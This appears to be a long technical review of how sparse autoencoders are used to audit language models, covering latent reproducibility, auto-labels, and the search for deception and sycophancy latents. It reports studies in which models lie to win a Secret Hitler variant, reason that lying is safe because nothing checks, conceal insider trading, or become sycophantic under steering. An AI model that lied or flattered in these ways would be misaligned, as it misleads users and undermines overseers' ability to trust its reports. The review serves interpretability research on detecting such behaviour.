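Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. The share was 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each extra run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

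Some of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only its label could predict where it fired with 86.5% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and fired on short groups of letters inside longer words. Latents shared by more runs had better labels on average, but a good label doesn't show that a particular latent will recur in another run.

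In the Pythia experiments, the overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary got wider or as more latents were active per token, and rose with longer training. The overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early and last layers. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty (the sum of the latent activations) shared more latents than TopK SAEs. This difference and the smaller widths may explain why Leask and colleagues had found over 90% of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2.

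Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK on language-model activations and found it more consistent than the standard design. Their score is an average similarity over matched latents, so it isn't comparable with a share of latents above a threshold. The ranking of the two designs remains in dispute. Brzozowski and Chung mention that one reason may be that the studies had different numbers of dead latents (latents that never fire).

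The largest experiment is by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent $i$ in one run, they estimated the probability that it reappears in another:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $\mathbf{w}_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ in run $k$, and $N = 95$ is the number of other runs. The bracket equals 1 if run $k$ has a match and 0 if it doesn't. The average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

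The share of unstable features measured in one dictionary doesn't apply to others. When the dictionary's width rose from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In the main GPT-2 setting, longer training lowered the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Raising L0, the number of active latents, helps latents catch more cases but makes them less reproducible in TopK dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50%. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that the share of latents recurring in all three runs was 64% with 64 active, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. The last setting is extreme, because 256 is half the number of dimensions in that model's activations and 69% of the latents never fired. Even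 among those that did fire, only about 16% recurred.

### Why equal loss does not fix the latents

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds to the shape of the loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. A better training method would avoid the poor minima, but it would not help where several dictionaries have exactly the same loss.

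Suppose that part of a model's activations lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in every direction. A dictionary has four latents in this plane, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Their activations can't be negative, so the dictionary rebuilds each point from the two latents on either side of it, or from one if the point lies along a latent. If all four latents are rotated by 45 degrees, the new dictionary also rebuilds every point with at most two active latents. The two dictionaries have the same error, L0 and average L1 penalty, so the training loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

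The closest match between an original latent and a rotated one has a cosine similarity of cos 45°, or 0.71. Suppose flattery lies at 45 degrees. The rotated dictionary has a single latent for it, while the original represents it as an equal mix of the latents at 0 and 90 degrees, each of which also fires on many other things. An auditor using the rotated dictionary would report a flattery latent and one using the original would not, although both dictionaries contain the same information.

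At the usual threshold of 0.7, all four latents would just barely count as shared. The match gets worse with more dimensions. In four dimensions, a dictionary with eight latents, two for each axis, can be rotated so that no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any of the original ones. If the data are again spread evenly, the rotated dictionary has the same loss, but the matching rule finds no shared latents.

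Unlike the activations in the plane example, real activations aren't spread evenly, and most matches don't involve two equally good partners. Lim and colleagues found that a stable latent's second-best partner fires on different text. Rotation is a threat mainly in regions of activation space where the data favour no particular direction.

When the data favour a direction, the sparsity rule determines whether training will find it. If most points lay at 45 degrees, an L1 penalty would favour the rotated dictionary, just as it favoured a single latent for the blue square. A TopK design with two active latents would not favour either dictionary, because both can rebuild the points with two latents or fewer. This fits the finding that L1 dictionaries are more reproducible.

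Two auditors with identical dictionaries could still disagree about which latents fired on a transcript. For example, a dictionary could contain all eight latents from the plane, the original four and the rotated four. A point at 20 degrees would then equal 0.94 of the latent at 0 degrees plus 0.34 of the one at 90 degrees, and also 0.91 of the latent at 45 degrees plus 0.42 of the one at 315 degrees. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a similar construction to prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate while activating different latents.

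### Unstable latents and stable subspaces

If rotation explains why latents fail to recur, the unstable latents from different runs should span the same subspace, meaning that combinations of their directions should reach the same set of points. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well.

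However, that subspace is large. By the paper's measure, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture more than half of the average direction, so this overlap is only moderate evidence.

Gerasimov and colleagues make a stronger case with artificial data. They built 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane, and trained SAEs from several seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces that different runs learned for those 20 were still more alike than chance would produce. So rotation is enough to cause instability, although they don't claim that it causes every unstable latent in a real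 model.

They also removed latents in bulk to measure how much the unstable ones matter. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing the stable ones.

The auto-labels of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tro". GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

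This is mildly reassuring for an auditor, because a latent for deception would have a label about meaning rather than spelling. But it is only a tendency across thousands of latents. Unstable latents also fire less often, and deception is rare in ordinary text, so a deception latent may still be unstable.

Recurrence is worth measuring even when the labels look good. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many latents still got labels that predicted their firing well, but very few were stable across seeds.

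### Important latents that fail to recur

Auditing only the latents with the largest effect on the model can make the results depend more on the seed, as Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

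The cause is massive activations, a few extremely large values that language models produce at certain tokens. They stretch the activations along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), which accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2. An SAE has to reconstruct the activations along PC1 accurately. A TopK SAE can do this with one latent pointing along PC1, or with several tilted latents whose components perpendicular to PC1 cancel out. Each run finds a different set of these tilted latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

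The tiles look important in removal tests partly because their sideways parts normally cancel. Suppose two latents lean 80 degrees away from PC1 on opposite sides. To rebuild a point of length $a$ along PC1, each needs an activation of $a/(2\cos 80°)$, or about $2.9a$. Removing both gives a squared error of $a^2$. Removing only one gives about $8.3a^2$, because the other's sideways part is no longer cancelled. A high score in a removal test therefore partly reflects damage to the dictionary's own arrangement, and is weaker evidence of what the model represents. In four models, removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents reproduced 88% to 100% of the effect of removing the latents entirely.

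The same direction inflates the usual measure of a dictionary's accuracy, so an auditor who checks only that measure could think the dictionary is almost complete. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside PC1.

Their main repair, called bypass, removes the PC1 component from the activations before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%, including from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2. An auditor who can't retrain can instead drop latents whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excluded at most 4% of the latents that fire and raised the GPT-2 figure to 77.5%. It also made interventions more effective. In Pythia-1.4B, patching latents chosen from the top 50 changed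 the model's choice between "is" and "are" as intended in 32% of cases, up from none.

Neither repair makes the whole dictionary reproducible. The proportion of all latents shared between seeds stayed between 44% and 68%. Gemma 2's top 50 latents didn't need a repair, since 87% to 92% of them already recurred.

These results conflict much less than they seem to with the finding that unstable latents have little effect. Tiles are about 1% of latents, and across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that more important latents recur slightly more often, with a rank correlation between 0.11 and 0.19. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the average effect of large random groups, whereas Delisle and Tan examined the highest-ranked latents.

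Massive activations may also have had less influence on the earlier GPT-2 experiment. Its dictionaries explained about 89% of the variance, whereas a dictionary that reconstructed a first principal component containing 97% of the variance would have explained at least 97%. Different preprocessing could account for this, though neither study tested it.

Latents near PC1 only partly share a subspace across seeds. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces of a broader group of PC1-aligned latents across seeds, using a score on which 1 means identical. GPT-2 scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces of the same size. Pythia-6.9B scored 0.27, compared with 0.03 for random subspaces.

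### Training more reproducible dictionaries

An L1 penalty is the simplest way to make latents more reproducible, but it somewhat reduces accuracy. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the latents in an L1 dictionary with an L0 of 62 were stable and almost none were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK may avoid most of this loss. When Delisle and Tan did this on GPT-2, sharing rose from 6% to 95% among the top 50 latents and from 46% to 57% across the dictionary, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. Brzozowski and Chung (*Aligned Training*, 2026) also improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B by tying each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction.

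Nelson and colleagues asked when training must give the same answer every time. They proved that two SAEs trained on the same kind of data will have nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign, under four conditions:

- Both SAEs rebuild the activations with low error.
- The latents active on any two inputs are, taken together, close to perpendicular.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so no two always fire together.
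- Within each combination, the activations vary enough.

The difference between the two SAEs approaches zero as the error approaches zero. The plane example doesn't meet these conditions, because its two axes are active together on almost every input. Nelson and colleagues later checked the core of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original last condition was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

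They then changed the training of a TopK SAE in three steps. First, they allowed negative activations, so that one latent can cover a direction and its opposite. Second, they added a penalty that pushes latents active on the same input towards being perpendicular. Third, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, with 40 active per token. The last column shows the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

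| Training method | Average decoder similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Perpendicularity penalty added | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that roughly 23 of the 40 active latents are the same in both runs, and 0.63 means roughly 31. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap considerably, but the later changes reduced it, and the full method did slightly worse than plain TopK. On artificial data, the full method had raised the overlap from 0.11 to nearly 1. The theorem applies only when the error is low, and the full method achieved a low error on the artificial data but not on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the best solution is hard to find by training on real activations. For an auditor, the version with negative activations is the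 most promising, though it requires separate labels for each latent's positive and negative activations.

Another approach is to pool latents from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of many GPT-2 dictionaries, dropped near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two standard benchmark measures and slightly worse on two others.

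This kind of pool suits an auditor who wants latents that a colleague can find again. But it leaves out any latent that only a few runs found, so it is a poor basis for concluding that a model lacks some form of deception. To check for that, the auditor should search the latents from all the runs before discarding the rarer ones.

### Repeating another auditor's finding

Suppose an auditor reports that a latent for concealing mistakes fired in a set of transcripts. A second auditor can take four steps to test how much this finding depends on the random seed.

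1. **Retrain.** Train several new dictionaries with the same settings and different seeds, and confirm that their decoders differ at the start. It is safest to vary the order of the data as well, although this may make little difference. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, two runs shared 46.6% of latents when the order varied and 45.8% when it was fixed, in slightly different comparisons.
2. **Match.** Find the closest latent in each new dictionary, with the activations centred on zero so that a common offset doesn't inflate the similarity. Then check that the two latents fire on the same tokens and have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied a vision model, recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the model's output, alongside how many have similar directions.
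3. **Report the recurrence rate.** Give it as a count, such as "matched in three of four runs". Small counts leave much uncertainty. A latent that recurs in four out of four runs could still have a true reappearance probability as low as 0.47, at 95% confidence. Nine out of nine raises that lower limit to 0.72.
4. **Fall back on the subspace.** If the latent doesn't recur, select the group of latents that respond to concealed mistakes in each run, using the same labelled examples, and compare the subspaces that the groups span.

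For the last step, let the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, with $p$ and $q$ columns. The score that Delisle and Tan used is then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|\mathbf{U}^\top \mathbf{V}\|_F^2}{\min(p, q)}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $\mathbf{U}^\top\mathbf{V}$. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other, and random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space average $\max(p,q)/d$. Small groups therefore make much better evidence than large ones. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, two random planes would have an overlap of about 0.0005, so even a score of 0.5 would be striking.

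In the plane example, one run gives the latents at 0 and 90 degrees, and the other gives those at 45 and 135 degrees. These latents may have no convincing match in the other run, but the overlap is 1 because both pairs span the same plane. The auditors can fit a single direction inside that plane to the labelled examples. Both will arrive at 45 degrees and can report that direction instead of either dictionary's latents.

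Retraining takes little compute for small models. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary on 512 million activations from Pythia-160M in about four hours, but a wide dictionary for a frontier model takes far more compute. An auditor who can train only one dictionary can estimate which latents would recur with another seed. Lim and colleagues predicted recurrence from six statistics of a single dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how similar a latent's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents more similar to their neighbours recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

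A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M also worked on GPT-2, with an AUROC of 0.77, once the statistics were rescaled for the new model. The tests covered only TopK dictionaries on models of up to 410 million parameters, and all the runs saw the data in the same order. For a frontier model, the classifier's predictions can help an auditor choose which latents to examine first, but they can't replace a second run for the latents on which a finding depends.

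## Finding latents labelled deception or sycophancy and checking the labels

Once an auditor has a dictionary, they need to find the few latents that concern deception or sycophancy. Auto-labels are the obvious place to start, because nobody can read the examples for 65,000 latents. But a latent can recur with every training seed and still have the wrong label, so the auditor has to test the label separately.

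### Searching by label and by contrast

The simplest method is to search the labels for words such as "deception" or "falsehood". *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) used a language model to judge whether each latent was related to sycophancy. The model received a definition of sycophancy, the latent's label and the tokens on which the latent fired most strongly. This could pick up a latent labelled "eager agreement", which a keyword search would miss. Neither method is likely to find a latent whose label leaves out the concept.

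The alternative is to collect honest and dishonest examples and rank the latents by how differently they respond:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{dishonest}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{honest}}\right|$$

Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ over each set. This ranking needs no labels, but $\Delta_i$ is also large for latents that respond to any other difference between the sets. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a few latents whose response reversed when a model was instructed to deceive. Those latents might respond to the lie or just to the instruction, and the paper didn't test whether they affect the model's output.

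In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) searched the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet mainly with prompts. They often kept only the latents that fired on every prompt about a concept and on none of a set of unrelated prompts.

Strong activation is a poor guide to which latents affect an answer, though. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects on the answer but was only the 70th most active. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Ranking by attribution, an estimate of each latent's effect on the output that takes little compute, found eight of the ten with the largest effects. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls this example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is a good reason to rank candidates by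 estimated effect on a dishonest answer as well as by $\Delta_i$.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used labelling pipeline. They ran each dictionary on 10 million tokens of mostly web text and recorded where its latents fired. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of each latent, based on 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. At their prices, a million labels cost about $200.

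The choice of excerpts affects the label. When the labelling model saw only the strongest activations, its labels were precise but often didn't fit the weaker ones. When it saw examples from every level of activation, some labels became too vague to be useful. The excerpts are also short, and Paulo and colleagues expected the pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on longer passages. This matters for deception, because a sentence such as "I didn't use the leaked data" looks honest unless the reader knows what happened earlier.

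A second language model scores a label by using it to make predictions about text that the first model wasn't given. The table gives four of the scores that Paulo and colleagues describe.

| Score | What the second model does with the label |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token |
| Detection | Picks out the excerpts on which the latent fires |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires |
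| Intervention | Judges whether text written under steering fits the label better than ordinary text does |

The first three scores measure how well a label predicts a latent's activity on text similar to the text used to write the label. Suppose a latent fires on news reports of fraud and has the label "deception". The second model would easily pick out the fraud reports, so the label would get a high detection score even though the test contained no case of a model lying.

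The scores of individual labels are also surprisingly unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

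The numerator is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance when the same latent is scored again. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its ICC was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus when only the wording of the label changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when the pipeline drew a new random sample of examples. The ten best-scoring latents in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. The labels stayed similar in meaning, so comparing them would not have revealed that the scores were unstable.

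This instability doesn't show up in the mean auto-labelling score, which was 0.839 in Chanin's five repeated runs and varied by only about 0.004. But an auditor relies on a handful of labels, so a stable mean is little help. Averaging each candidate's score over several samples is more useful. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, raising the detection ICC to 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good, would take about 14 samples for Pythia and 40 for Apertus, which is practical for a shortlist.

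### The safety-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues carried out the first prominent search for safety-related latents in a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They found latents for sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, "biding time", insecure code and biological weapons.

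*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested many of these latents by steering. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "stop and smell the roses." Without steering, Claude pointed out that the saying is old. With the sycophantic praise latent fixed at five times its highest observed activation, Claude called the user an unmatched genius. In another test, raising the secrecy latent made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

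In another test, Claude was asked to forget a word. By default, it falsely claimed that it had, which was impossible because the word was still in its input. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Amplifying that latent made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Amplifying a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. A search for latents labelled "lying" would have missed the conflict latent, so this case favours inspecting which latents are active during a known lie.

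Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these discoveries, because a model trained on many stories about betrayal and flattery should have such latents even if it is harmless. They distinguished between representing the concept of lying, being able to lie and actually lying. They described the latents as plausibly useful for safety but didn't claim to have shown this in practice. They also noted that another dictionary might group concepts related to dishonesty differently, which could change some results, although they had seen no evidence of this.

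The labels are also uncertain because the dictionaries were trained on general text that included none of the dialogues used to train Claude as an assistant. The passages that most strongly activated the "biding time" latent were about people waiting for revenge, and those for sycophantic praise included lines flattering the emperor Nero. Steering experiments showed that these latents can change Claude's behaviour, but did not show how often they activate when Claude flatters or deceives someone unprompted.

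### Text about lying and a model that lies

A latent that fires on text about deception will also fire when an honest model summarises a fraud trial, and it may not fire when a model lies in plain language about an unrelated topic. To distinguish it from a latent that fires when the model itself is being deceptive, an auditor needs examples in which the topic and the behaviour vary separately.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) has suitable data from Among Us, a game in which a few Impostors hide among the Crewmates. The researchers sorted each statement by the speaker's role and by whether it contained a falsehood. They used the data to test probes, but the same design works for latents. The table shows when two ideal latents would fire, one for having a deceptive role and one for stating a falsehood.

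| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmate | Neither | Falsehood latent |
| Impostor | Role latent | Both |

An auditor who compared only truthful Crewmates with lying Impostors couldn't distinguish the two latents. Examples of lying Crewmates and truthful Impostors are harder to get. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced all 1,616 Crewmate lies by having the models replay turns with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. Of the 1,616 truthful Impostor statements, 1,303 also came from replays with added instructions. An instructed lie may be represented differently inside the model from an uninstructed one, so a good result on these two groups isn't conclusive.

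A single "sycophancy" label can also cover behaviours that a model represents separately. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreeing with a user's factual errors to agreeing with their opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual direction changed it by only 19. An auditor of that Llama model should look for both kinds, even after finding a convincing "sycophancy" latent.

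### The Secret Agenda study

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labelled as deceptive respond when a model lies to win a game. The game was a version of the party game Secret Hitler in which a hidden Fascist Leader wins by getting elected president. Each model received an invented transcript of five rounds and took over as the Leader in the sixth. Two other players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them and the new president could pardon offenders. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win.

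All 38 models lied at least once, and many gave elaborate assurances. Gemma 2 said it was "unequivocally" a Liberal and promised transparency. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned beforehand that it could lie because the system had no way to check. Models still lied when the researchers replaced the political parties with snails and slugs, although not every model lied every time. In a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted it was aligned with the Liars.

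DeLeeuw and colleagues then searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". They tested the matching latents on examples of lying from the game and examples from an earlier experiment in which a simulated stock trader concealed insider trading. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of these examples. Only one latent, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

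This supports the distinction between text about deception and deceptive behaviour. A latent for misinformation in news has no obvious reason to fire on "I am a Liberal". The result for the secrecy latent is harder to interpret because the game is about secret roles, so the latent might fire just as much on an honest answer. The paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't show that the dictionary had no latent for this kind of lie, since the researchers looked only at latents that their label search found in a single dictionary. Absorption could also have kept a general deception latent from firing.

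Next, they tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dictionary from the company Goodfire. They chose over 100 latents by hand, many with labels about deception, and turned them down and up while the model played the snails-and-slugs version. Llama still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Neither suppressing nor amplifying a latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" helped. Suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

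The appendix lists some exceptions. Maximally suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it made the model's text much less coherent. Amplifying a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Amplifying the latent labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. So at least one deception label described an effect on behaviour, although the latent wasn't necessary for the lies in the game.

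The last experiment used latents without their labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that tempted a Llama 70B model to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses into those that carried out the trade, those that found a trade but didn't execute it, and refusals, which were the majority. They then plotted the latent activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together on a flat map. Responses that traded and responses that refused formed visibly separate groups with both an 8B model's dictionary and a 70B model's.

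The latents that best separated the groups were labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These labels suggest the groups differed in topic or format. A response that places an order contains a quantity and trading commands, which a refusal usually lacks. The categories also don't measure deception directly, because a model can make an illegal trade without hiding it. A fairer test would compare responses that all place an order and differ only in whether they conceal the reason for it.

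The study has no probe baseline either, so it can't show that the dictionary contributed anything. The same groups might separate equally well in the raw activations, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* found no clear gain from a dictionary in detecting deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues also don't report accuracy on new prompts, so some of the top latents may fit these 149 prompts by chance.

Each model played only 2 to 30 games, and some of the records were lost when a platform and an account closed. A model that lied in both of two games could still have a true lying rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no computing budget and present their findings as preliminary. The study is good evidence that an auditor can't assume a deception label describes when a model lies, but much weaker evidence that SAEs in general can't detect lies.

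### Labels for random networks and random latents

A useful control for auto-labels is to run the same pipeline on a network that has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with a random GPT-2. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 latents from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. But scores were close to chance in a stricter control, in which each token received new random numbers every time it appeared.

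Latents from random networks can get good labels because these networks preserve some structure from the text. The word "fraud" enters a random network as the same list of numbers each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on it, and a language model can label that latent easily. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. An auditor can therefore rewrite the examples without the words "lie", "fraud" and "deceive" and check whether a "deception" latent still fires.

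*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in February 2026, randomized the SAE instead of the language model. The researchers fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a third version, they trained the decoder but kept the cosine similarity between its directions and their starting directions at 0.8 or more. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of editing facts in the model, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

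The third baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point, and the encoder can learn freely when to fire. The results show that a score near 0.9 is weak evidence that a latent's direction matches something the model uses, but because the baseline can still learn this much, they don't show that trained latents are meaningless.

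The same paper tested whether SAEs could recover 3,200 known features from artificial activations with 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most frequent features. If this holds in language models, a dictionary is especially likely to miss a rare form of deception. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the low recovery rates depend heavily on the design and the data.

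An auditor can't use general benchmarks to determine which dictionary has the better labels. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and computed 34 benchmark scores. Only seven scores could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and the auto-labelling score was not one of them. On several of the others, a different variant won with each seed. Chanin's tests with known, artificial features couldn't include auto-labels, because those features have no meaning in words. For a single behaviour, a small set of examples with known answers is more informative than a high benchmark score.

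### Steering as a test of a label

Steering tests whether a latent affects behaviour in the way its label suggests. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, gives the usual formula:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the latent, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes in the opposite direction. Some researchers instead fix the latent's activation at a chosen value, such as zero. If the label "sycophancy" is right, a positive $\alpha$ should make the model more sycophantic and a negative one less so.

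A change in behaviour under steering is not enough to confirm a latent's label, because any large intervention can disturb a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) has a good set of controls for steering sycophancy. The researchers repeated their experiments with random directions of the same size and had a judge score each answer for coherence as well as sycophancy. They also measured how much steering disrupted the model's predictions of ordinary text. In multiple-choice tests they swapped the order of the options, since a model that has simply become more likely to pick "Agree" can look sycophantic.

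An auto-label's score is little help in choosing what to steer. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the average label scores of 90 SAEs, trained on three models, with how well their latents steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation fell to roughly zero. Steering with these latents scored about 50% higher than with the best earlier method of choosing latents by their effect on the output.

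A latent that steers well can also fail to detect the feature it steers. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied small networks that sometimes store two features as opposite directions. If a latent points exactly towards the first feature, subtracting its direction pushes the network towards the second, but the latent never fires on the second because its activation can't be negative. In a well-trained SAE, the closely matching latent never fired for 2 of the 22 features that had one. The same was true of 1 of 7 such features in a published GPT-2 dictionary, which is too few to estimate a rate. An auditor who plans to monitor a latent therefore has to test its firing separately from its steering.

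Failed steering is harder to interpret. Suppose a model lies whenever its activations have a component above 5 along some direction, and three latents contribute 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 10. Suppressing any one latent leaves 6 or 7, so the model still lies, and each latent looks irrelevant when tested alone. Suppressing any two leaves 3 or 4, and the model stops lying. In a dictionary trained with another seed or width, a single latent might contribute all 10, and an auditor who suppressed it would report that the label was right.

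This could explain part of the Secret Agenda result, in which suppressing three latents together sometimes stopped the lie. With 100 candidates, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which is too many to test. An auditor can instead suppress the latents that are active together on known lies, and compare the effect with that of suppressing the same number of unrelated latents. A simpler explanation is that some of the steered latents were already inactive when Llama lied, in which case setting them to zero would do nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report which ones were active.

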